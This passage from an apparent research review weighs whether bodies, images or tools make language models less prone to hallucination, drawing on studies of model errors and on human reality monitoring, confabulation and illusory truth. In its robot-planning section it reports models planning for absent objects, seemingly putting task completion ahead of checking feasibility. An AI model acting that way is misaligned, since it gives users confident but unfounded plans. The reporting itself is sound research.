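Activations are less informative about repeated errors too. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict how a model's answers to a question would vary over 30 attempts. The probes had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which the model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those on which it kept giving the same wrong answer. The weaker signal for repeated errors is the best evidence in these experiments for the separation claim.

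### Associations that override the question

Models can make repeated errors even when they have all the facts they need. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of a model that has to choose whether a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The description rules out Einstein, but "special relativity" is so strongly associated with him that the model may choose him anyway.

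They wrote 2,925 questions like this about pairs of similar scientists. Each description fitted both people except for one decisive fact. The researchers also asked about that fact separately for each scientist, to check whether the model could recall it. They turned off web search and other tools. In a second version, they put both scientists' profiles in the prompt.

| Model | Reasoning | Errors, names only | Errors where the model knew both facts | Errors, profiles supplied |
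|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 2.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 34.5% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 6.3% | 0% |

The fourth column gives the error rate on only the questions where the model answered both separate questions correctly. These errors made up 36 to 80% of all errors, depending on the model. Gemini's low rates should be read with some caution because the researchers used a Gemini model to write the questions. The models also had to pick one of two names, so these figures don't show how often they would invent something if they were free to decline.

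Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a simple model in which two associations compete. The odds of the tempting answer against the correct one are at least roughly

[π(tempting) / π(correct)] × [strength of tempting / strength of correct]

where π is how common each association is in the training text, and strength is how reliably an association leads to its answer. If both lead to their answers equally reliably and one is ten times as common, the odds favour it by about ten to one. The derivation assumes, however, that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two, and whether a model uses the decisive fact in the prompt is the very thing in question.

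Their data also count against the simplest version of the explanation. All the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, the error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors depend on the link between a person and a particular prize, post or field, not on fame in general. They may be right, but they couldn't count such links because they had no access to the training text.

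They also wrote 500 questions about everyday situations, based on a puzzle about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models answer that you should walk because the distance is short, though anyone who has washed a car would probably see that the car has to be there. The error rates on the 500 questions were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. None of these models has a body, so something else must account for the tenfold difference between them, even though the puzzle seems to support the embodied view.

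The scientist errors were hard to detect from inside the model. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance, and three methods that read activations scored between 0.57 and 0.66. A checker that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles scored 0.99. For errors of this kind, checking written records works far better than any signal yet found in the model.

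### Knowing more and declining more

A model can make fewer false statements by answering more questions correctly or by declining more often. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two, but a test that deducts points for wrong answers can. Kalai and colleagues scored Gemini 3 Pro under both rules, with and without their consistency check, so we can roughly estimate how often it answered wrongly and how often it declined. If the model got the same share of questions right under both rules, the difference between its two scores is the share it got wrong, and it declined the rest.

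| Gemini 3 Pro, 4,326 factual questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual answers | 71% | about 25% | about 4% |
| Two consistent answers required | 61% | about 6% | about 33% |

The consistency check cut wrong answers by about three-quarters, entirely by making the model decline more often. When the model had no correct answer to give, it answered wrongly instead of declining about 86% of the time before the check and about 15% after. The model's outputs therefore contained enough information to catch most of its errors, but it didn't use that information without the check. The remaining 6% were presumably repeated errors, which comparing two answers can't catch.

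Models other than Gemini also rarely decline to answer. In the Wikipedia test by Calderon and colleagues, fewer than 5% of responses across all the models were partly correct, unverifiable or refusals. But the instruction to reply with only an answer probably discouraged models from declining.

Larger models store more facts, but storing a fact doesn't ensure that a model can retrieve it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. The share it had stored but couldn't retrieve grew, reaching 40% when models answered without reasoning.

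Training can improve recall directly. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions without written reasoning, rewarding only correct answers. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions, so that a model could not improve by memorising answers. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, accuracy rose from 30% to 46% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 35% to 50% for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.

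The models could already produce most of the newly correct answers before training, if given enough attempts. An untrained model often needed 16 or 32 attempts to do as well as the trained one did in one or two, and with 256 it could usually find the same facts. The more often a correct answer had appeared among 128 samples before training, the more likely training was to make it the model's first choice. Better formatting is unlikely to explain much of the improvement, because training Llama to imitate correct answers should also have improved its formatting, but it barely changed accuracy on these questions.

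The reward depended only on whether the model answered other questions correctly, and it included no sensory information. It still made correct answers more likely on facts that did not appear in this training. This is hard to reconcile with the strong explanation claim, at least for facts a model has stored.

The training did not help with facts a model had not stored. On SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult questions, all three of the smaller models scored below 6% both before and after training. Like ordinary accuracy scoring, Yang and colleagues' method gave no credit for declining to answer, so models had no incentive to say "I don't know" instead of guessing.

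## Whether images, robots or tools make models more accurate

Better training can help a model recall facts it has stored, but the model has to get any other facts from an outside source. According to the embodied view, the best source is the world. A model that could look around and handle things could check its sentences against what it found, so it should write fewer plausible falsehoods.

To test whether images or a robot body make models more accurate, researchers could train two models of the same size on the same text and give only one of them the images or body. They would ask both models the same questions, let them decline to answer, and count the false but plausible answers. They should also train a third model on the same text plus an equal amount of extra non-sensory data, such as parish registers, because more data of almost any kind might improve accuracy.

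The topics of the questions would matter. If the model with a robot body got better at answering whether a ladder fits in a car, but not at answering how a bishop died, it would only have learned about physical objects. The strong explanation claim predicts that it would also invent fewer events, such as railway accidents.

None of the closest studies meets this standard. Most compare models that differ in more than their use of images, or add a simulated body to an already trained model.

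### Learning from pictures

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared human and model ratings of 4,442 English words. The questions included how exciting or calming a word is, and how much people experience the thing it names by smelling it or by moving their torso. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. When the researchers asked ChatGPT the sensory questions in their original form, it kept responding that it had no body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

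They tested two pairs of models. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on text alone and GPT-4 on text and images. Google trained PaLM on text alone and Gemini on text and images. The table counts a feature as matched if there was no evidence that the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Images in training | Non-sensory features matched (of 7) | Sensory features matched (of 6) | Motor features matched (of 5) |
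|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models matched people on some non-sensory features but on no sensory or motor ones. This fits the embodied view, and Xu and colleagues conclude that human-like concepts seem to need considerable sensory and motor input. They also suggest that the motor results may be poor because people seldom describe movements in writing. If so, the models lack text about how people move, and more of it could help.

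GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on features that people associate with sight, such as how easy something is to picture. How strongly people associate a feature with sight accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains across the 18 features, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Xu and colleagues see this as evidence that images helped.

Images probably helped, but they can't explain all of the improvement, because the models in each pair also differ in ways their developers haven't disclosed. On taste, GPT-3.5's agreement with people was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other. For GPT-4 the gap was only 0.05, even though people's ratings of taste and sight are almost unrelated. DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text, also performed about as well as GPT-4.

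Concepts of this kind have a limited connection with facts, and none of the study's questions were about whether a particular event had happened. Someone who knew exactly how a Victorian railway carriage smelled would have no better idea whether Bishop Stubbs died in one. A poor grasp of sensory features could still cause errors on some topics, such as how a spice tastes or how hard it is to carry a mattress upstairs, but the study didn't test this.

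#### Teaching a model the ratings

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, brought a model's sensory ratings closer to people's without giving it any new senses. They used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model. Although it accepts images, before this training its ratings of how much people experience things by sight correlated with human ratings at −0.08. They trained it further on human ratings for 2,358 English words and tested it on an evaluation set of 1,572.

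To measure overall agreement, they calculated how similar each pair of words was in the model's ratings and in people's, then correlated the two sets of similarities. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the English score to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of English words.

The improvement depended heavily on the form of training. When Wu and colleagues taught the model using questions and answers, its ratings of individual words were on average no closer to people's than before. So some of what the model learned from the ratings may have been how people fill in rating scales. The ratings also came from people with bodies, so they still drew on bodily experience. But the model could learn from that experience without having a body itself, as those who think text is enough would expect.

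Rating a word is also easier than describing it. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that 21 language models differed greatly and consistently from people when listing the properties of abstract concepts. It also gives evidence that Google's Gemma models have internal features related to sensory, social and other aspects of concepts. The models' answers may therefore leave out information that their activations contain, as with the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall.

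#### Tests with images and limited text

In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, Jones, Bergen and Trott adapted four psychology experiments for models that combine language with images. The original experiments studied "embodied simulation", in which a description activates the senses, movements and feelings that would go with it. For example, someone who reads about a nail going into a wall may recognise a picture of a horizontal nail faster than one of a vertical nail. These experiments can show whether a model processes descriptions as people do, but not whether it can tell true descriptions from plausible ones, because people can picture a railway accident whether or not it happened.

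The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models, comes closer to a controlled comparison because it limits the training text to 100 million words. In 2024 it added a track for models that learn from text and images. No entry in that track beat the organisers' baseline models. The tests covered skills such as grammar and answering questions about pictures, but did not measure how often a model invents facts. Models trained on so little text would also know few facts.

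### Planning for a simulated robot

Models that accept images have their own version of the problem, called object hallucination, in which they mention things that aren't in the picture. Researchers often measure it in one of two ways:

C = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

P = absent objects mentioned / absent objects tested

Suppose a picture shows a table and a plate, and the model describes a table, a plate, a fork and a knife. C is 2/4. If the researchers chose to test for a fork and a lamp, P would be 1/2.

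*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) used both measures to study language models that plan tasks for simulated household robots. In these systems, software converts images from the robot's camera into a list of objects and their states. The language model reads the list and an instruction, then writes goals in a formal notation, for example that the soap should be inside the washing machine. Other software turns the goals into movements.

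The researchers created 2,574 prompts in two simulators by altering existing tasks so that the instruction no longer matched the scene. Sometimes they added an object to the instruction that wasn't in the scene, or removed an object the task required. In the most extreme version, they replaced the scene with an unrelated one, so the correct response was to make no plan. For example, the instruction might be to put a book on a shelf when the room contained only a scanner, a table and a floor.

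The table gives C for five of the 12 models in VirtualHome, the harder simulator.

| Model | Original task | Absent object in instruction | Necessary object removed | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 37.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 52.6% |

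Chakraborty and colleagues report that their changes made hallucination up to 40 times as common. The multiple is so large partly because the original rates were tiny. Some of the errors were also minor compared with planning to shelve a book that doesn't exist. In one task, a model was told not to bump into a printer that wasn't there, and its plan included not touching the printer. In another variation, the researchers renamed objects in the scene and counted a hallucination if a model wrote "bucket" when the list used "pail".

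The models made these mistakes even though they had a list of what was in the room. A plan could also avoid hallucinated objects and still not make sense. One model, instructed to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, planned to turn on the shower. These failures resemble cases where a model had the right information but didn't use it. The models seemed to prioritize completing the task over checking whether it was possible.

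This experiment doesn't show whether having a body makes a language model more accurate. The robot had a simulated body, but the language model had learned from data its developers collected beforehand, not from trying to pick up objects and finding them missing. Here it only read a list and wrote goals. A low error rate wouldn't have shown that a body helps, either. Gemini 2.0 Flash made far fewer mistakes than GPT-4o with the same lists and no more of a body, so the difference between them must come from something else, such as how their developers trained them.

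#### Adding a picture or a correction

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the effect of perception more directly in a smaller experiment. They gave three models that accept images a picture of the scene, a text description, or both. The instructions mentioned objects that were not in the scene, and the table shows P.

| Model | Picture only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 7B | 31.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
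| Llama 11B Vision | 46.9% | 41.5% | 36.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.7% | 33.0% | 24.1% |

Adding a picture to the text lowered the rate by 5 to 9 percentage points. The model and the text stayed the same, so this is closer to the ideal test than comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and the result is what we would expect if the embodied view were right. But pictures alone worked worse than text alone. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the benefit of having both to checking one source against the other, so the improvement may come simply from having a second source. The models also received only a picture, and the experiment covered only the objects in a room.

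Corrections in text had larger effects in some cases. When the instruction mentioned absent objects, Llama 3 8B had a P of 60.5%. General advice about avoiding hallucination lowered it to 46.0%, and a message that named the absent objects lowered it to zero. With unrelated scenes, the general advice lowered P from 66.5% to 59.1%. Naming the absent objects lowered it to 25.4%, which means the model still included about a quarter of the absent objects tested.

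### Observing and acting in small worlds

Robot simulations make it hard to tell whether a model's error comes from misreading the scene, losing earlier information or failing to detect that a task is impossible. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) separates these failures by using three small worlds in which software keeps a complete record of what is true. The worlds are a grid of rooms where fires spread and floods rise, chess, and recorded sessions in which an AI agent typed commands into a Linux computer. The researchers could vary what a model observed and mark its answers automatically.

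The table shows the share of wrong answers for two models that reasoned before answering.

| What the question requires | GPT-5.5, grid | GPT-5.5, computer | Claude Opus 4.6, grid | Claude Opus 4.6, computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading something in the current observation | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 9.5% |
| Remembering earlier observations | 5.9% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 10.2% |
| Working out causes or effects | 25.3% | 0.9% | 25.2% | 10.4% |
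| Recognising that the answer can't be known | 0.1% | 23.1% | 3.4% | 39.4% |

Strong models rarely misreported information given to them directly. They had the most trouble predicting what would happen next in the grid, such as which squares a flood would cover, and recognising when the record didn't contain the answer in the computer sessions. A single defect, such as the lack of a body, doesn't easily explain why the hardest kind of question differs between the two settings.

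The models received all the observations as text, so the tests don't involve perception in the ordinary sense. The form of the text also affected accuracy. GPT-4o was wrong 6.8% of the time when it received a list describing the grid and 13.6% of the time when it received a map drawn in text characters.

Some grid levels also contained written notices, a few of them false. Models tended to rely on the notices over their own observations. This seems to support the embodied view, since a creature that had learned by acting might give more weight to what it saw. But accurate notices could also increase errors. On one level, Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning answered 42.0% of questions wrongly with a correct notice explaining the rules, and 28.4% without a notice. Liu and colleagues suggest that written rules can disrupt reasoning that would otherwise have worked.

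#### The effect of acting

One comparison isolated the effect of acting by having models answer questions either while steering themselves through the grid or after seeing the same route as a finished record. Acting often reduced errors in models that reason, by up to 13.2%, mainly on questions about causes and effects and about what can't be known. It sometimes increased errors on questions about earlier observations and on long tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute the mixed results to a trade-off between useful feedback from acting and the extra effort of navigating.

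This is better evidence that acting helps than the household simulations provide, because the route was the same in both conditions. But the only "body" was a position on a grid, and the models moved by writing. The result therefore fits Ma and Narayanan's argument that a program could have a causal connection to its surroundings without being physically present in them.

Time to reason had a much larger effect in chess. GPT-5.5 got 0.3% of the questions wrong when it could reason at length and 48.3% when it had to answer at once. The boards were the same both times, so better observation can't explain the difference. But in the grid, extra reasoning raised Opus 4.6's error rate on causes and effects from 20.1% to 25.2%.

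### Records, code and outside checks

Retrieval is the most direct remedy for facts that nobody can observe any more, such as how Stubbs died. A program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. The answer can then track the record in the sense defined earlier, since a different obituary in the collection would change the answer. In Hu and colleagues' experiment on similar scientists, supplying the relevant profiles removed nearly all the errors.

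Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, tested how retrieval affects accuracy on questions about rivers in the United States. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered 50.1% of questions correctly from its parameters alone and 89.5% when it also received five retrieved passages. The size of the gain is uncertain because they ran each test once and used different numbers of questions, 12,174 without retrieval and 23,781 with it. They also say they created only 17,726 questions, fewer than the number used in the retrieval test.

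Retrieval also leaves room for errors. A search can return the wrong passage, and a model can misread the right one or answer when the passages don't contain the answer. Ackermann and Emanuilov cite research by Magesh and colleagues (2025), in which commercial legal research tools that use retrieval hallucinated in 17 to 33% of cases.

#### The licensing oracle

Ackermann and Emanuilov propose a stricter check, which they call a licensing oracle. It uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact in three parts, such as a river, the relation "flows into" and another river. Software extracts each claim from the model's answer and looks it up in the graph. It also applies logical rules, such as that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. If a claim fails, the system declines to answer.

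The system was 89.1% accurate, about the same as with ordinary retrieval, but it gave no false answers to questions the graph didn't support. On 595 questions about which philosophers influenced which, it was 89.0% accurate and again gave no unsupported answers.

These results are weak evidence. The experiment used the same graph to filter claims and to judge them, which largely guaranteed a score of zero false answers. A language model wrote about 15% of the information attached to the rivers, so some errors could have been counted as facts. The evaluation also assumed that the software extracted every claim perfectly, and the logical rules caught only half of the contradictory claims. Still, the experiment illustrates how a system can withhold unsupported statements without a body or any change to the language model.

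#### Information and feedback

Running code gives a model a different kind of check. If it writes a program to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, the result depends on the letters rather than on what people usually write. A crash also shows that something was wrong with the program. *HalluWorld* doesn't measure how much this improves accuracy, because in its computer tests the models read the results of commands that another model had chosen. But those tests show that strong models can usually report such results correctly.

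Developers can also build checks into training. Yang and colleagues improved recall this way by rewarding correct answers. Training on human ratings brought GPT-4o mini's sensory judgements closer to people's. Both methods changed the model itself, using text and numbers.

These methods do different things, so feedback is too simple an explanation for their results. Retrieval gives a model information it lacks. A message that a washing machine isn't in the room corrects a particular mistake, while a reward changes how the model answers later questions. A body could do any of these things for some topics, since someone who tries a locked gate gets both information and a correction. The studies suggest that accuracy depends more on whether a model gets and uses the relevant information than on whether that information comes through a body.

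Supporters of the first view can reply that tools only constrain a model that still can't tell truth from plausibility. Ackermann and Emanuilov make this argument, and say the need for an outside check supports their theory that language models only produce coherence. Floridi and colleagues also recommend better tools and verification but warn against "attributing any understanding to stochastic, pattern-completing systems". In their account, hallucination is inherent in the architecture, and tools widen the range of questions a model answers soundly.

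The reply is correct about the licensing oracle, which would work the same way if the model's activations contained no truth signal. It is less convincing about training with rewards, which changes the model's parameters. It also doesn't support the claim that models confuse true text with plausible text because they lack a body, since a database can supply the constraint without one.

Perception is also an outside constraint, since people who understand a sentence about a bear on a beach still have to look or ask to find out whether it's true. A defender of the first view could answer that people at least know when they need to look. Many current models are worse at this. In the computer sessions, even GPT-5.5 gave a definite answer to nearly a quarter of the questions that the record couldn't settle.

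## Whether having a body lets people tell true stories from coherent ones

The embodied view depends on the assumptions that people can tell true accounts from merely coherent ones and that they do so with their senses. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' contrast between human and machine judgement depends on both. If having a body is enough to tell the two apart, people with working senses should seldom mistake a coherent falsehood for the truth. If a body is necessary, people who lack a sense should be unable to separate truth from plausibility about things normally perceived through that sense.

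### Where a memory comes from

Someone who remembers locking a gate may have locked it or may only have thought about locking it. In 1981, the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed that people tell the difference by examining the memory itself, which they called reality monitoring. *The neural signature of reality-monitoring* explains that, on this theory, memories aren't labeled with their source, so people infer it from cues. *Verbal Lie Detection* describes the main ones. Memories of real events tend to include sights, sounds and smells, and details of where and when the event happened. Memories of imagined events tend to include traces of the thinking that produced them, such as the inference that you must have worn a coat because the night was cold.

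The most specific support for the embodied view is that perception leaves sensory detail in memory and people use that detail as evidence, whereas a pure language model has never perceived anything.

But imagination can supply the detail too. In *Discriminating memories for actual and imagined taste experiences*, blindfolded volunteers tasted four common fruits and imagined the taste of four others, concentrating on either a few or many of each fruit's sensory qualities. When asked a week later which fruits they had tasted, they were accurate about those they had imagined in little detail, but tended to think they had tasted those they had imagined in rich detail.

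Reality monitoring also helps people judge whether they perceived something or imagined it, which is a narrower question than whether a story is true. A reader who remembers both biographies of Bishop Stubbs saw both on a page, so both memories contain the same kind of sensory detail. From that detail she can judge that she read about the railway accident, but not that it happened. She could judge that only if she had been at the bedside. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be distinguishing sentences in its training text from sentences it made up. The features for known and unknown names in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 do a crude version of this.

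People judge their memories partly by how plausible they are, given what they already know. *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* gives the example of someone who remembers a flying pig and correctly concludes that they imagined it, because pigs can't fly.

### True and false recognition

Psychologists can reliably produce false memories with lists of related words. If people study "web, insect, bug, fly" and similar words, many are later very confident that "spider" was on the list, though it was not. They misremember it because it fits so well with the other words. According to *True and False DRM Memories*, people will even say whether a man or a woman read the missing word to them.

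Cabeza, Rao and colleagues (2001), in *Can medial temporal lobe regions distinguish true from false?*, looked in the brain for a difference between true and false memories that people can't report. Twelve young adults watched a video of two speakers reading lists of related words, then took a recognition test while a scanner measured their brain activity. The hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, was active during both true and false recognition. The neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus, which earlier research had linked to the context of an event, was more active when the memory was true than when it was false.

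Slotnick and Schacter (2004), in *A sensory signature that distinguishes true from false memories*, ran a similar test with abstract shapes, which are harder to remember as words. Participants called 63.7% of the studied shapes "old", as well as 55.6% of new shapes that resembled them and 26.2% of unrelated new shapes. We can convert these averages to a rough AUROC by assuming that familiarity follows a bell curve with the same spread for each type of shape. Participants then score about 0.76 at telling studied shapes from unrelated ones, but only about 0.56 at telling them from lookalikes, not far above the chance level of 0.5.

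The early visual areas, where the cortex first processes input from the eyes, were more active when participants recognised a studied shape than when they wrongly recognised a lookalike. Later visual areas were active in both cases. Slotnick and Schacter then compared studied shapes participants recognised with studied shapes they called new. The early areas responded to both, so their activity reflected earlier exposure to the shape whether or not the person was aware of it. Only activity in the later areas matched what people said. If participants had been able to use the early signal, they should have rejected the lookalikes, so Slotnick and Schacter concluded that this signal may be inaccessible to consciousness.

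This is close to the control reading of the separation claim, with people in place of models. Brain scans could show a difference between true and false recognition that participants' answers did not reflect. Similarly, the probes of Gekhman and colleagues ranked the right manufacturer of a bus above the one the model usually named. Sensory contact had left a usable record, but people did not always use it.

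Imaging studies disagree about whether true and false memories differ in brain activity. *False memories in forensic psychology* reports that several studies link sensory areas mainly to true memories. *Evidence of memory from brain data* describes support for this idea as mixed and cites a review that found considerable overlap between the brain networks for true and false memories. Most studies of the medial temporal lobe, the region that Cabeza and colleagues examined, have found no difference between true and false memories.

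### Telling imagination from sight

Memory adds a delay during which details can fade. Nadine Dijkstra, Stephen Fleming and others have studied the more basic case of deciding whether something is in front of you now or only imagined.

The question arises because the brain uses some of the same cells for seeing and imagining. The Simons Foundation's *seeing and imagining are handled by the same brain cells* (2026) describes a study that recorded nearly 1,000 neurons in 16 patients with electrodes in their brains as they looked at 500 pictures of everyday objects. When the patients later imagined some of the objects, nearly half of the neurons that had been active during viewing became active again.

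Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, asked people online to imagine a patch of tilted stripes while they watched flickering noise. On the last trial, without warning, real stripes gradually appeared in the noise until they were just about visible. The real stripes tilted either the same way as the imagined ones or at right angles to them. Each person did this trial only once, because anyone who learns that real stripes may appear starts to look for them.

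Participants judged stripes that matched what they were imagining to be real 41% of the time, and stripes at right angles to it only 25% of the time. If people recognised what they were deliberately imagining and discounted it, the matching stripes should have seemed less real. Among those who saw matching stripes, the people who judged them real reported more vivid imagery, with an average rating of 3.12 compared with 2.16 among those who did not.

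Dijkstra and Fleming explain this with a simple rule. Let s be the strength of the signal from the eyes and i the strength of the signal from imagination. The person judges the pattern to be real if

s + i > θ

where θ is a threshold. Suppose θ is 1. Faint stripes with a strength of 0.7 would seem imaginary on their own, but real if the person was also imagining the same stripes at 0.4. Imagination alone would usually fall short, but a very vivid image with a strength of 1.1 would seem real with nothing on the screen. In a second experiment, with 339 people and no real stripes, those who wrongly reported a real pattern had again imagined more vividly.

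A later experiment, reported in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, located such a signal in the brain. According to Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality, And When It Fails*, 26 people in a scanner looked for faint patterns while imagining the same pattern or a different one. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area, predicted whether they would call a pattern real, whether or not it was. Another region, the anterior insula, seems to apply the threshold. Nobody has yet shown that the fusiform activity causes the judgement. Dijkstra plans to test this by stimulating the area, according to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*.

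These experiments are the best evidence that sensory contact gives people a cue that a text predictor lacks. Seeing normally produces a stronger signal than imagining, so the threshold usually separates the two. But signal strength is only a proxy for reality, as likelihood is for truth, and people have limited insight into when it fails. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) report this in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*.

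The brain also has to combine the cue with others. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, consider someone who imagines turning a couch to see whether it will fit through a door. The simulation is useful only if it draws on what the person has learned from moving real objects, which is a good reason to expect a body to help with such questions. But the person must not conclude that the couch is already indoors. Neither the richness of the image nor the sense of controlling it always distinguishes imagining from seeing, so they argue that the brain needs a further process to weigh the evidence. Plausibility probably matters too. Dijkstra told Scientific American that however vividly you imagine a pink elephant, you probably won't think it is real.

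### Confabulation

Some patients have lost part of this process while their senses still work. They tell false stories without meaning to deceive anyone, which neurologists call "confabulation", the word Harnad prefers for the errors of language models. The usual cause is damage to the underside of the frontal lobes or to regions connected with it. The neurologist Armin Schnider described a 58-year-old woman in hospital who was convinced that she had to go home and feed her baby, who was in fact over thirty. Her story was coherent and would have been true decades earlier, but seeing and hearing the hospital around her did not correct it.

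Schnider proposes that a healthy brain filters out memories irrelevant to the present before the person becomes aware of them, and that the damage disables this filter. If he is right, the senses supply evidence about what is real, but a separate process has to apply it.

Research on schizophrenia suggests the same. In one common task, participants see familiar word pairs such as "bacon and eggs", some in full and some with only the first letter of the second word, which they have to complete. They later try to remember whether they saw the second word or thought of it themselves. *Reality monitoring impairment in schizophrenia reflects specific prefrontal cortex dysfunction* links patients' difficulty in remembering this to the front of the brain, not to their senses.

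A defender of the embodied view could reply that the process of weighing evidence develops only through years of perceiving and acting. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Sorting Out What is Real* (2017) reports Johnson saying that reality monitoring improves during childhood as the functions of the frontal lobes develop. Children accumulate experience over the same years, so this can't show whether experience or frontal development matters more. But the patients show that a lifetime in a body, followed by continued perception, is not enough to tell true stories from coherent ones.

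### When repetition feels like truth

Healthy people make a related mistake every day. They tend to judge a statement as truer if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people read a set of statements, then rate the truth of a second set that mixes some of the first with new ones. The size of the effect is the difference between the average ratings for repeated and new statements.

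*The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) analysed data from 567 people who rated the truth of statements immediately, a day, a week or a month after first reading some of them. Repeated statements had an average rating of 4.52 and new ones 4.14. This effect is modest, but it appeared at all four intervals. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people some trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* reports the effect in people aged 5 to 80.

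The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take ease as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber point out that ease and truth often go together, so people learn to use ease as a marker of truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* adds that a coherent argument is also easier to process than an incoherent one, and that people respond to the feeling of ease whatever produced it. A coherent story can therefore feel true to a person partly because it is coherent.

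Repeating a false statement can make it seem truer even to people who know it is false. Reading "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" twice, for example, can make it more believable to someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest. Most psychologists had assumed that knowledge would prevent this. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) checked what each participant knew after the ratings, and found that repetition raised the truth ratings of statements that contradicted that knowledge. Participants did not always use what they knew, which Fazio and colleagues called "knowledge neglect".

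They compared two accounts of how this happens. In one, people search their knowledge first and rely on ease only if they find nothing. In the other, ease comes first. Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that they rely on ease and answer "true", and G the probability that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. The probability of accepting a false statement is then

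Knowledge first: (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

Ease first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

Suppose a person knows the subject well (K = 0.8), guesses evenly (G = 0.5), and repetition raises their reliance on ease (F) from 0.1 to 0.2. If they consult knowledge first, the chance of accepting the falsehood rises only from 11% to 12%. If they rely on ease first, it rises from 19% to 28%. The data fitted the second account better. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) has since re-examined that conclusion, but the basic effect is secure. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite evidence that the effect extends to highly implausible claims.

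Having a body did not prevent any of this. The participants resembled the language models that could recall the fact ruling Einstein out but still chose him because of his strong association with relativity. A small shift in ratings is much less serious than inventing a biography, though, and knowledge still matters a good deal in most human judgements. Even so, people also use a cue that resembles likelihood, even when they know the correct answer.

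### Knowing about things one has never seen

People born blind learn about colour and much of the visible world from what others say, so they offer a partial test of the separate question of whether people need a particular sense to get the facts right.

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that blind people's concepts strongly resemble those of sighted people, even for objects and events that most people learn about by looking. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, though a few did not. However, they didn't use colour when sorting the fruits and vegetables into groups, so they knew the facts about colour but did not treat them as important.

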